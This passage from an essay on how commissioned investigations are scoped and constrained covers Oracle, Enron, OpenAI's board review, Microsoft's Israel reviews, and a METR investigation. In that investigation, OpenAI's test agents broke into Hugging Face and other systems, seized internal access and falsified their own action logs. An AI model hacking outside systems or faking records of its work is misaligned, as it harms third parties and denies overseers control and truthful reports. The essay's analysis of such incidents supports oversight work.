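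Letting judges apply their own business judgment was a bigger departure, and the law review note suggests the court may have gone too far when shifting the burden of proof might have been enough. But a committee can follow every procedure and still recommend something no disinterested person would accept, and the extra step lets a judge reject that recommendation.

### Oracle and Stanford

In January 2001 four Oracle directors sold shares. One of them, the chief executive, Larry Ellison, received more than $894 million. On 1 March the company announced that it would miss its earnings forecast, and the share price fell 21% in a day. Shareholders sued, alleging that the four had traded on inside information.

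Oracle formed a committee of two directors who had joined the board after the sales: Hector Garcia-Molina, a computer scientist, and Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses and met with the committee 35 times. In a 1,110-page report, the committee concluded that Oracle should not pursue the claims.

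The judge, Leo Strine, in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), refused to end the suit. Both committee members were professors at Stanford University, and three of the four men they were investigating had ties to it:

- Michael Boskin was also a Stanford professor. He had taught Grundfest in the 1970s, and the two sat on the steering committee of the same economic policy institute.
- Donald Lucas chaired that institute's advisory board, and its conference centre bore his name. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money. He had also given the law school $50,000 worth of stock after Grundfest made a speech at his request, and about half of that went to Grundfest's research.
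- Ellison had discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme at Stanford, and had told a newspaper that he would leave the university his house, worth over $100 million.

The committee's report had mentioned only that Boskin taught at Stanford and that Lucas had made some donations, including the $50,000. The shareholders' lawyers learned the rest when they gained access to documents and questioned witnesses. Strine said this came as "some shock".

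The committee replied that both professors had tenure, so neither Stanford nor the accused could punish them. It argued that a director lacks independence only when someone dominates and controls him. It also pointed out that Stanford had denied admission to one of Ellison's children. Strine agreed that nobody controlled the professors, but he rejected the committee's test because it would let a wealthy director investigate his own brother. He asked instead whether a director might, for any substantial reason, be unable to decide with only the company's interests in mind. Such reasons include money, friendship, loyalty and the awkwardness of accusing a colleague one will meet at the faculty club.

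The committee's claim that its members hadn't known about most of the donations did not help its case. Strine thought they must have noticed some of the ties, and that investigators who missed facts that were so easy to find did not inspire confidence.

Strine did not accuse either man of bad faith, or assume that Grundfest would go easy on Boskin, his old teacher. Grundfest might have been harder on Boskin to avoid the look of favouritism, but either way the connection would have been on his mind. Because the committee had already failed on independence, Strine never assessed the quality of its investigation, and that work carried no weight in the motion. The committee's conclusion may well have been right, and Strine himself ruled for the defendants in 2004, after the suit had gone ahead.

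### How much friendship the courts allow

Directors tend to know one another, and a rule that excluded every acquaintance would leave few people to serve. In *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners* (2022), a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Seitz, accepted a committee whose members had noticeable ties to Dean Kehler. The restaurant chain El Pollo Loco had set up the committee to examine share sales by insiders, including $118 million worth by an investment vehicle that Kehler helped run. Kehler had recruited two of the committee's three members to the board. One, Carol Lynton, had dined with the Kehlers about twenty times since the 1980s. Kehler had told the other, William Floyd, that "we did nothing illegal" and nothing unethical, though the optics did not look good.

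The committee passed the independence test for several reasons. Its members had no business relationship with the company and no part in the share sales, and nobody disputed the independence of the third member, who agreed with the result. The members had also disclosed their ties to Kehler from the start. Seitz contrasted this with Oracle's committee, which had not disclosed most of the Stanford connections. Disclosure is easy for a sponsor, so its absence is a reason for suspicion.

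The lower court also applied its own business judgment, but only to ask whether an independent decision maker could reasonably have accepted the committee's recommendation. It found that one could. One justice dissented from the Supreme Court's approval, so even experienced judges looking at the same record can disagree about independence.

### Enron's two reviews

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president of the energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, about deals between Enron and partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, also ran. She proposed that independent lawyers and auditors investigate. Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, the company's regular outside law firm. The firm reported to Derrick in a letter dated 15 October 2001. *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (2002), course materials by the law professors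 Baird and Picker, reproduces the letter.

Derrick and the firm had agreed beforehand that the lawyers would ask only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a broader investigation. They would not second-guess the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or analyse every transaction. The lawyers formally interviewed nine people at Enron, including Watkins and Fastow, and two Andersen partners. They didn't interview anyone who had left the company, or any outside investor in the partnerships. They also consulted colleagues at the firm who knew the legal issues in the deals. The firm was to some extent reviewing its own work, because it had been commenting on Enron's financial disclosures.

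Several things in the letter should have worried Derrick. Enron and Andersen both called the accounting "creative and aggressive". Watkins had heard a rumour that one of Fastow's partnerships had received a cash fee that recovered its whole investment in a group of vehicles called the Raptors. Fastow and Enron's chief accountant volunteered that the partnership had got back at least its initial investment in each Raptor, though through an early transaction in Enron shares rather than a fee. Andersen was comfortable with this, and the lawyers had agreed not to question Andersen. The lawyers concluded that no broader investigation was necessary, but warned that the deals' "bad cosmetics" could bring lawsuits and bad press.

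The next day Enron cut shareholder equity by $1.2 billion, partly because of the partnerships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight*. The article quotes law school dean Matthew Spitzer, who compared the inquiry to asking people in the dry rooms of the sinking *Titanic* whether they saw any water. The firm said it had no clue about the real nature of Enron's problems.

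At the end of October, Enron's board set up its own committee and brought in William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, to lead it. Powers joined the board solely for this purpose, according to a U.S. House hearing. The committee's counsel was Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a predecessor of WilmerHale. Powers, Troubh and Winokur issued their *Report of Investigation* (2002) on 1 February. Salon's *Enron execs blamed* (2002) gives its length as 218 pages.

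| | Vinson & Elkins, 2001 | Powers committee, 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Enron's general counsel | Enron's board, through a special committee |
| Prior ties | Enron's regular law firm, with lawyers who knew the deals | A chair new to the board, but also a long-serving director |
| Scope | Whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a broader investigation | The dealings between Enron and the partnerships |
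| Findings | No broader investigation needed, but a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits | Fastow had enriched himself; management, Andersen, the lawyers and the board had failed |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, the committee found that employees involved in the partnerships had received tens of millions of dollars they should never have had. Its findings also supported Watkins's analysis of the Raptors, as a speaker noted at another U.S. House of Representatives hearing two weeks later.

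The Powers committee blamed Enron's board even though the independence of one committee member was doubtful, so independence alone does not explain the difference. Herbert Winokur had been an Enron director since the 1980s and had chaired the board's finance committee, which approved dealings with the larger of Fastow's partnerships in 1999. A Delaware judge would have questioned his independence closely.

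Circumstances had also changed. A harsh report in October might have brought Enron down, but the company went bankrupt on 2 December, so by February a favorable report could have saved little. The wider scope probably mattered at least as much as who sat on the committee, since the Powers committee could trace where the money went and Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to.

### Whether reputation keeps reviewers honest

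Defenders of commissioned reviews argue that law firms have a strong reason to be honest whoever pays them, because clients hire them for their credibility. If a firm whitewashes one client's conduct, they argue, the next board that has to convince sceptical investors will hire someone else, and the firm will lose more in future business than it earned from the fee.

Delaware judges give this argument some weight when they assess directors. Seitz described independence as a question of whether a committee member would rather risk her reputation or her relationship with the person under investigation. The lower court in that case thought Lynton's standing in the restaurant industry gave her a reason to act independently.

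WilmerHale's history also fits the argument, because a harsh report evidently didn't deter later clients. After Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering helped produce a report that blamed the client's own board, other companies, including WorldCom and OpenAI, still hired the firm or its successor, WilmerHale, for sensitive investigations.

Vinson & Elkins was one of the biggest and most highly regarded law firms in the country and had a great deal to lose, but it still accepted the limits and wrote the letter. It did face consequences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Collapse of Enron Corporation* (2002) lists its managing partner among the witnesses at a hearing in March 2002. Four years later, one of its partners was still defending the inquiry at the criminal trial of Lay and former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling, where he testified that office gossip and the footnotes of financial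 reports had fuelled many of Watkins's concerns (Graczyk, *Outside law firm probed complaints*).

But Vinson & Elkins faced consequences only because Enron collapsed and Congress investigated. Had Enron survived, the letter would probably have stayed in Derrick's files, and no future client could have held it against the firm. Concern for reputation disciplines reviewers when people can find out that a review was poor, which they seldom can if the reviewers report in confidence. A firm whose poor review is exposed can also point to the limits its client set, as Vinson & Elkins could.

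The firm needs the good opinion of the boards and executives who hire it, and while some of them want a firm known for toughness, others may prefer one known for discretion. A good reputation also doesn't remove a conflict of loyalties, which is why Strine could praise both Stanford professors and still rule against their committee.

Committees seldom side with the people suing their colleagues. In 2019 the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a case in which a later Oracle committee had decided that a shareholder should be allowed to pursue his suit. *Garner exception to attorney client privilege*, a post on a Delaware litigation blog, described this as a rare situation. Such decisions may be rare because most of these suits are weak, but their rarity is also what one would expect if reputation restrained committees only a little.

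### Applying Delaware's test to OpenAI

No court has applied *Zapata* to the committee that oversaw the WilmerHale review. The committee wasn't asking a court to end a shareholder suit, and the nonprofit had no shareholders. But judges have extended the test before. Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board* describes a 2020 case at the office-rental company WeWork. After control of the company changed hands, a new committee wanted to stop a suit that an earlier committee had been pursuing, and the judge used a similar analysis. The test can also be used to assess OpenAI's committee, but the result would not be a legal ruling.

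Taylor and Summers had no part in the firing, which supports the committee's independence. Altman's part in choosing them weakens the case for it, but Delaware's courts have not treated such a role as decisive. An accused director led the recruitment of Oracle's committee members, and Strine objected to their ties to Stanford. El Pollo Loco's committee passed the independence test although Kehler had recruited two of its members.

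Altman's return before the review is harder to defend. Strine mentioned a HealthSouth committee whose chairman had cleared the chief executive in a press release before the investigation. OpenAI's new board didn't go that far, but a judge would want to know whether Taylor and Summers felt free to undo the reinstatement.

The number of documents WilmerHale read suggests real work, although El Pollo Loco's committee reviewed more than 249,000, about eight times as many, in its review of a share sale. A judge would care more about whether the evidence supported the conclusions. El Pollo Loco's committee explained its reasoning in 377 pages, while OpenAI has published only a short summary.

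OpenAI has also not published several facts that a Delaware judge would want:

- what business, financial or social ties Taylor and Summers had to Altman and to OpenAI's large investors
- what Altman told them about the firing before they joined the board (Grundfest had questioned Ellison about the allegations before joining Oracle's, and Strine thought the committee should have disclosed it)
- whether WilmerHale had worked for OpenAI, Altman or Microsoft before the review, or has since
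- what the committee's instructions to the firm said

On the public facts, OpenAI's committee would probably fail the *Zapata* independence test, because the company must prove independence and OpenAI has published too little to do so. This is a much weaker criticism than saying Taylor and Summers were biased. If the missing facts are harmless, OpenAI could answer most of it by publishing them.

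## The question the reviewers are asked

OpenAI has not published its committee's instructions to WilmerHale. They would matter even if nobody doubted the committee's independence, because honest lawyers with every document still answer only the question the sponsor asks. That question sets which events, period and people they examine, and so which facts can come up. It also sets the standard for judging those facts, such as the criminal law, the grounds for dismissal or ordinary good sense.

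### One weekend, three answers

Ashcombe, an invented company, sells software that recognises faces. Its published rules forbid police use, although the law allows it, and the chief executive's contract obliges the board to dismiss her if she knowingly breaks those rules. One Saturday night a child disappears and the police ask Ashcombe for help. The chief executive can't reach any directors, so she lets officers run the software on a railway station's cameras for 24 hours. They find the child. On Monday she tells the board what she did.

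The board hires a law firm, and nobody disputes the facts.

- Did she commit a crime? No, because the police use was legal.
- Did her conduct require dismissal? Yes, because she knowingly broke the rule and her contract leaves the board no choice.
- Was it wise? A sensible reviewer could say yes, since a life was at risk and she kept the use short and owned up to it.

All three answers can be correct. Ashcombe could announce that lawyers had cleared its chief executive, found a breach that required her to leave, or endorsed her judgment, depending on which question it asked. The directors knew the rough facts before they hired anyone, so they could have predicted at least the first two answers. A board in that position can choose the result by choosing the question, without pressuring the lawyers.

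A small change to the example makes it more like the usual corporate scandal. Suppose the contract permits dismissal but doesn't require it, and the police were looking for the organiser of a peaceful protest. Then her conduct was legal and dismissal was optional, but her decision was bad. A board that wanted to keep her would ask whether her conduct was legal and whether it required dismissal, but not whether her decision was good. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" answers the second of these questions.

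A narrow scope can have the same effect. If the lawyers look only at that weekend, they won't learn that she had made four similar exceptions the year before, and they will mistake a pattern for a single emergency.

### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI services such as translation through Azure, and Israel's Ministry of Defense is a customer. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's electronic spying unit, according to a later AP article in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access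 to Cloud and AI Products*.

In a statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. After interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It had also found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or its code of conduct for AI. The company admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

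Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the company also wouldn't say whether it or the firm had consulted the Israeli military.

The finding of no evidence of harm was nearly certain from the start. To reach the opposite conclusion, reviewers would have had to trace a recording from a server to an intelligence analyst and then to an airstrike or an arrest. Most of those steps would have taken place inside the military, where Microsoft's employees and files would seldom show them. So this question barely met the first of the three conditions, that an adverse finding was possible. The reviewers probably described their search accurately when they reported "no evidence", but readers could learn little from that about whether people in Gaza had been harmed.

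The finding about the terms of service is harder to excuse. Microsoft later said that those terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The May review therefore already covered the kind of use that the Associated Press had described in February, and company records could have provided evidence about it. The reviewers could have made an adverse finding on this point but did not.

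One likely reason is whom they asked. Arab News, citing *The Guardian*, reported that the May finding was understood to rest on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States had begun to doubt what those staff told them. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by a business and human rights think tank, says that "those who knew most told the least".

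### The second review

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto a segregated part of Azure. The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes.

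Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of any such surveillance, "including through the external review it commissioned". The company was now using a review that had found nothing as evidence that there had been nothing to find. (The Israeli military went further and said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to square with Microsoft's own statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud services.)

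Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, while the review was still under way, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off some services to a unit of the ministry.

| | First review (reported in May 2025) | Second review (announced in August 2025, first results in September) |
| --- | --- | --- |
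| Prompt | Employees' concerns and press reports | *The Guardian*'s article of 6 August |
| Question | Had anyone used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or had the ministry broken Microsoft's terms? | Had a military unit used Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians? |
| Reviewers | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Covington & Burling, with technical consultants |
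| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Answer | No evidence of either | Evidence that supported parts of the article |
| Consequence | None announced | Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services |

Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the data the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises customers not to. The evidence was indirect and included the ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands.

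In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting and that the company was taking steps to ensure compliance. He did not write that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms, although several news reports said the company had found a violation. Microsoft later said that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was allowed.

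The standard of judgment therefore seems to have changed along with the question. A lack of evidence was enough to leave the ministry's services in place in May, but in September partial evidence was enough to suspend some of them unless the ministry could explain itself. Requiring less evidence to act against a customer is reasonable here, since a company can restore a suspended service if the suspension turns out to be wrong.

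The practical effect was modest. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the move did "no damage" to the military's operational capabilities. Hossam Nasr, a former employee whom Microsoft had fired after a protest, called it a "significant and unprecedented win" but pointed out that most of the company's business with the military remained intact. Sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) recounts.

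### Why the answer changed

Microsoft says the reason was new evidence. In August it said that *The Guardian* had raised "additional and precise allegations", and in September Smith thanked the newspaper because its outside sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access without breaking its privacy commitments.

This is only partly convincing. Covington found support for the article in Microsoft's own records, and the documents leaked to the reporters were also Microsoft's. The storage reportedly began in 2022, so much of this material must already have existed when Microsoft reported its first result. Microsoft mainly learned where to look from the article, which named a unit, a country, a kind of file and a rough volume. Some of that was already public, since the Associated Press had connected Unit 8200 to Azure in February.

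The August question was narrower than the May one and concerned something Microsoft's records could show, which also helped produce a less comfortable answer. A cloud company can't see who died because of a recording, but it does keep records of how much storage a customer uses and where. The change of question can't fully explain the different answers, though, since the May finding on the terms of service already covered surveillance.

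Outside pressure came before both reviews and grew between them. In May, an engineer interrupted a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares asked the company to examine how it oversees customers who misuse its AI. After the second review started, protesters occupied Smith's office, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). But most shareholders don't seem to have been pushing very hard, since in December 2025 they rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks worked.

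European law may have worried the company more. IHRB reports that Microsoft was alarmed to learn that its use of servers in Europe exposed it to regulators there. The same article contained both this new reason to act and the new details, so an outsider can't cleanly separate the effect of the pressure from that of the evidence. Microsoft's internal records would be a better guide, but the sequence suggests that the article both gave the company specific claims to investigate and made it riskier to ignore them.

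### What Microsoft did in 2026

Microsoft's later steps went beyond the question it had given Covington. Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli business, left in May 2026. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that he left after the company's global management investigated the Israeli office's work with the ministry. According to Globes, the investigators looked at other military units besides Unit 8200 and at whether the Israeli managers had been open with headquarters. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment beyond pointing to its announcement that he was leaving. Several other managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office.

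In June 2026 Microsoft published a closing account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, but the firm had gone on to suggest improvements to Microsoft's processes at the company's request. Microsoft promised five sets of changes, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a closer look at employees' foreign security clearances, and a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously.

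The summary does not mention the departures in Israel. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. If so, the published findings leave out a question the reviewers pursued, although the promised changes to security clearances would make sense as a response to it.

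Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 finding that it had no evidence of harm to people in Gaza. The second review had addressed a different question, so the company could keep the earlier finding without defending it.

### The AnyVision audit

Microsoft had hired Covington for a similar job six years earlier. In June 2019 AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, announced a $74 million investment from investors including Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12. NBC News and other outlets then reported that AnyVision's technology was being used to watch Palestinians throughout the West Bank. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general who worked at Covington, led an audit. According to PBS's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition startup*, his team was asked in October whether the uses of AnyVision's technology complied with Microsoft's ethical principles against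 facial recognition for mass surveillance.

The audit ended in March 2020. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) reported that the technology did not power and had never powered the mass surveillance programme alleged in the press. Covington therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of AnyVision's pledge to Microsoft. The first claim is stronger, because it means the evidence demonstrated that there was no such use, while the second means only that Covington failed to prove a breach.

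Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision* records that Covington confirmed Israel used the technology at border crossings with the West Bank. Whether that counts as mass surveillance depends on the definition. Someone who considers scanning people's faces on their way to work mass surveillance could accept every fact in the audit and still reject its conclusion.

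Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies. It said it did so because a minority investor generally can't supervise a company selling sensitive technology closely enough. The auditors had determined whether AnyVision broke its pledge, but Microsoft based its decision on whether it was wise to own a small part of such a company.

The investor may also have wanted to end the bad publicity. But the reason it gave, which concerned how little an investor can see, would have been sound even if nobody had accused AnyVision. The case shows why it is risky to judge a review by what the sponsor does next, because a company can act against someone its reviewers have cleared and still not contradict them.

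Microsoft said in 2020 that it had more oversight and control over the use of its own technology. That advantage looks smaller after the company admitted in May 2025 that there were things it couldn't see.

### The case for narrow questions

It is easy to treat every narrow question as a trick, but there are good reasons to ask one.

The most obvious advantage of a narrow question is speed. Microsoft cut off services to the unit 41 days after announcing the second review, while the wider work on its processes did not become public until the following June. If Covington had first examined every contract with every Israeli authority, the unit could have kept using the services for months longer.

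Narrow questions are also fairer to the people under review. An executive who knows the charge can answer it, produce messages and name witnesses. Lawyers told to report anything troubling in ten years of someone's correspondence will find something about almost anybody. The accused then has to defend a whole career, and the reviewers have no obvious place to stop.

Finally, reviewers can more often prove the answer to a narrow question than to a broad one. Covington could establish from company records that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands. Human rights groups made a much larger accusation, that Microsoft's business contributed to grave abuses. To decide that, the firm would have needed evidence from inside the military, findings about what happened in Gaza and the West Bank, and a view on how responsible a supplier is for what its customers do. A law firm could have an opinion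 on that last question, but it would have no special authority, so readers who disagreed would have no reason to defer to it.

These arguments support starting with a narrow question, but they are weaker reasons for stopping there. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the September decision an "important first step", and the organization joined other groups in asking Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. Microsoft later widened its inquiries, but Covington's published follow-up deals with how to improve the company's procedures and contains no findings about what other military units had done.

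### When narrowing removes the dispute

A simple check is to write down the accusation as the accusers made it, then see if each possible answer from the reviewers would show whether the accusation was true.

Microsoft's second review does fairly well on this check. *The Guardian* had accused a unit of storing intercepted calls on Azure, and the reviewers looked for signs of that. Storage records couldn't show the files' contents, but they could make the accusation more or less likely. The May finding about harm does badly, because the answer would have been "no evidence" whether or not the accusation was true.

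Enron's first review fails more plainly. Sherron Watkins doubted the accounting, but Vinson & Elkins agreed in advance not to second-guess the accountants, so the review could hardly establish whether she was right. The published finding on Altman's removal likewise does not settle the former directors' complaint about his candour.

A sponsor can reasonably leave an issue out of a review if nobody disputes it, or if a regulator or a second review is already dealing with it. It can also split a large accusation into parts and start with the one that reviewers can settle quickly. It should say what it has left out, so that people don't mistake a partial answer for a full one. An omission is suspicious when the sponsor excludes the central complaint, gives it to nobody else, and then quotes the result as though the review had covered the whole matter.

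Even when a review's scope is limited in good faith, the next accusation may fall just outside it. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch privacy regulator to act against Microsoft over Al-Munasseq, an Israeli military app. Palestinians have to download it to get permission to travel for work, family visits or medical care. The groups say the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that a whistleblower inside Microsoft provided their evidence, and that Amnesty International examined it and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands.

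Covington's published findings concern stored phone calls, so they can't show whether the app breaks the same terms of service. This time the accusers have gone to a regulator, which can decide for itself what question to investigate.

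## What the reviewers are allowed to see

Reviewers whom a company has invited can't compel anyone to provide evidence, even if they have a fair question and no ties to anyone involved. They have to work from the material they get, and the company chooses most of it.

The documents are on the sponsor's servers, and its staff usually run the searches. At a software company, the best evidence may be a running system, which outsiders can test only if somebody gives them access. The sponsor also sets the deadline, and reviewers in a hurry will mostly read whatever they receive first. If the sponsor can remove passages from the final report, it can keep readers from learning some of what the reviewers saw.

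A large number of documents and interviews doesn't prove that reviewers had good access. OpenAI published WilmerHale's totals for both, but not how many relevant documents existed or who selected the ones it reviewed. A later review at the same company is much more informative about access, because the reviewers published the terms of their access and measured how much of the evidence they had.

### Six days at OpenAI

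In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. Its first statement gave only a basic overview, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure for a fuller one.

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate, and the two agreed on terms on 29 July. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

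METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access its three investigators had. At OpenAI's offices, they read logs of each agent's actions and written reasoning. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time.

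| Visit | Logs available | Share of the relevant activity | State of the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Much clearer, but important events might be missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% | A chronology, and new evidence of tampering |

OpenAI had picked the first logs by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out what this selection had missed, the reviewers used the tens of thousands of messages that the agents had left for one another. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the logs for the agent that had written each one. If the logs had been complete, they should have found that agent for nearly every message.

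After the second visit, the reviewers could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that clearly concerned the attack on Hugging Face to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the search on a larger sample, which produced the estimate of roughly 30%. With the final set of logs, the reviewers found the exact point at which an agent had written each of 93 messages out of 100, and the likely source of six more.

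Other reviewers could use this method. Lawyers given a chief executive's emails, for example, could sample messages from the recipients' mailboxes and check whether the chief executive's set includes them. The check catches careless or slanted selection better than deliberate fraud, because a sponsor that supplies both sets could remove the same item from each. METR found no sign that OpenAI had done this.

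The extra access changed the findings. On the third visit, the reviewers learned that some agents had falsified entries in the logs of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They eventually found clear evidence of this in at least 96 logs, about 7% of the total. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the reviewers would probably have treated those logs as accurate in the published report.

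On 3 August the reviewers sent OpenAI a detailed request for fuller data, but said they could go ahead with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer. Nine days later, after its own check had confirmed how much was missing, it invited them back to see a more complete set. OpenAI may have changed its mind partly because the published report would have described such a large gap, although METR credits the company's willingness to share.

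Working on the premises still caused problems. The reviewers wrote much of the report elsewhere, and when they went to add one episode, they could no longer tell whether an agent had gone through with a risky experiment. They had also seen other examples that they failed to collect before leaving.

### Eighteen days or one week

Accounts differ on which dates the reviewers could examine. METR says OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July (18 days). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post on Redwood's site, gives it as 7 to 13 July. Several critics complained that the review covered only one week.

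The two versions differ less than they appear to. The review formally covered 18 days, but virtually all the logs dated from 7 July or later, so the reviewers could say little about the first eleven days. METR's longer report is the better source for the formal dates because it also gives OpenAI's reasons for them. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers' remit did not include checking whether a model had gained such access earlier.

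Both periods leave out part of the incident. The technical report OpenAI published about it covers 8 May to 20 July. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, staff responded to a security alert, linked it to a test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Between 13 and 19 July, after the last day the reviewers could examine, agents gained extensive control over some of OpenAI's systems.

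The decision of 27 June fell within the 18 days, but the reviewers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its planned repairs. So they studied how the AI agents behaved, while OpenAI itself examined how its staff had handled the agents.

The reviewers published several adverse findings about the agents, but they had no comparable opportunity to judge whether a manager should have stopped the tests in May. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings itself and conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But readers have only the company's account of who knew what and why the warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

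### The model they could not question

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. The reviewers could read what it had done, but they could not use it, so they could not gather evidence by testing it themselves. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into another company.

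A log shows what an agent did in one situation. To find out why, an investigator would want to recreate that situation with one thing changed. For example, some of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. An investigator might be able to infer from the logs whether these agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if their instructions had said that they could give up, but could test this by running the model again with those instructions.

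METR had asked for this kind of access in public shortly before it went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and it wanted independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents. METR's own proposal is therefore a useful measure of what it got. The agreement with OpenAI left out three subjects from that proposal:

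- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it

By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, so the question about a wider pattern was reasonable.

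The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Many of the logs were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had. OpenAI also limited how much text the reviewers could process each minute, and raised the limit tenfold between their first and last visits. Without that increase, they might have been able to make little use of the larger set of logs in the two days they had.

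### Redaction and the reviewers' own caution

OpenAI could remove from the report any information that was not already public. But both sides had agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, so the public knows much about what they did not see.

The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, saying it needed to protect its intellectual property, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

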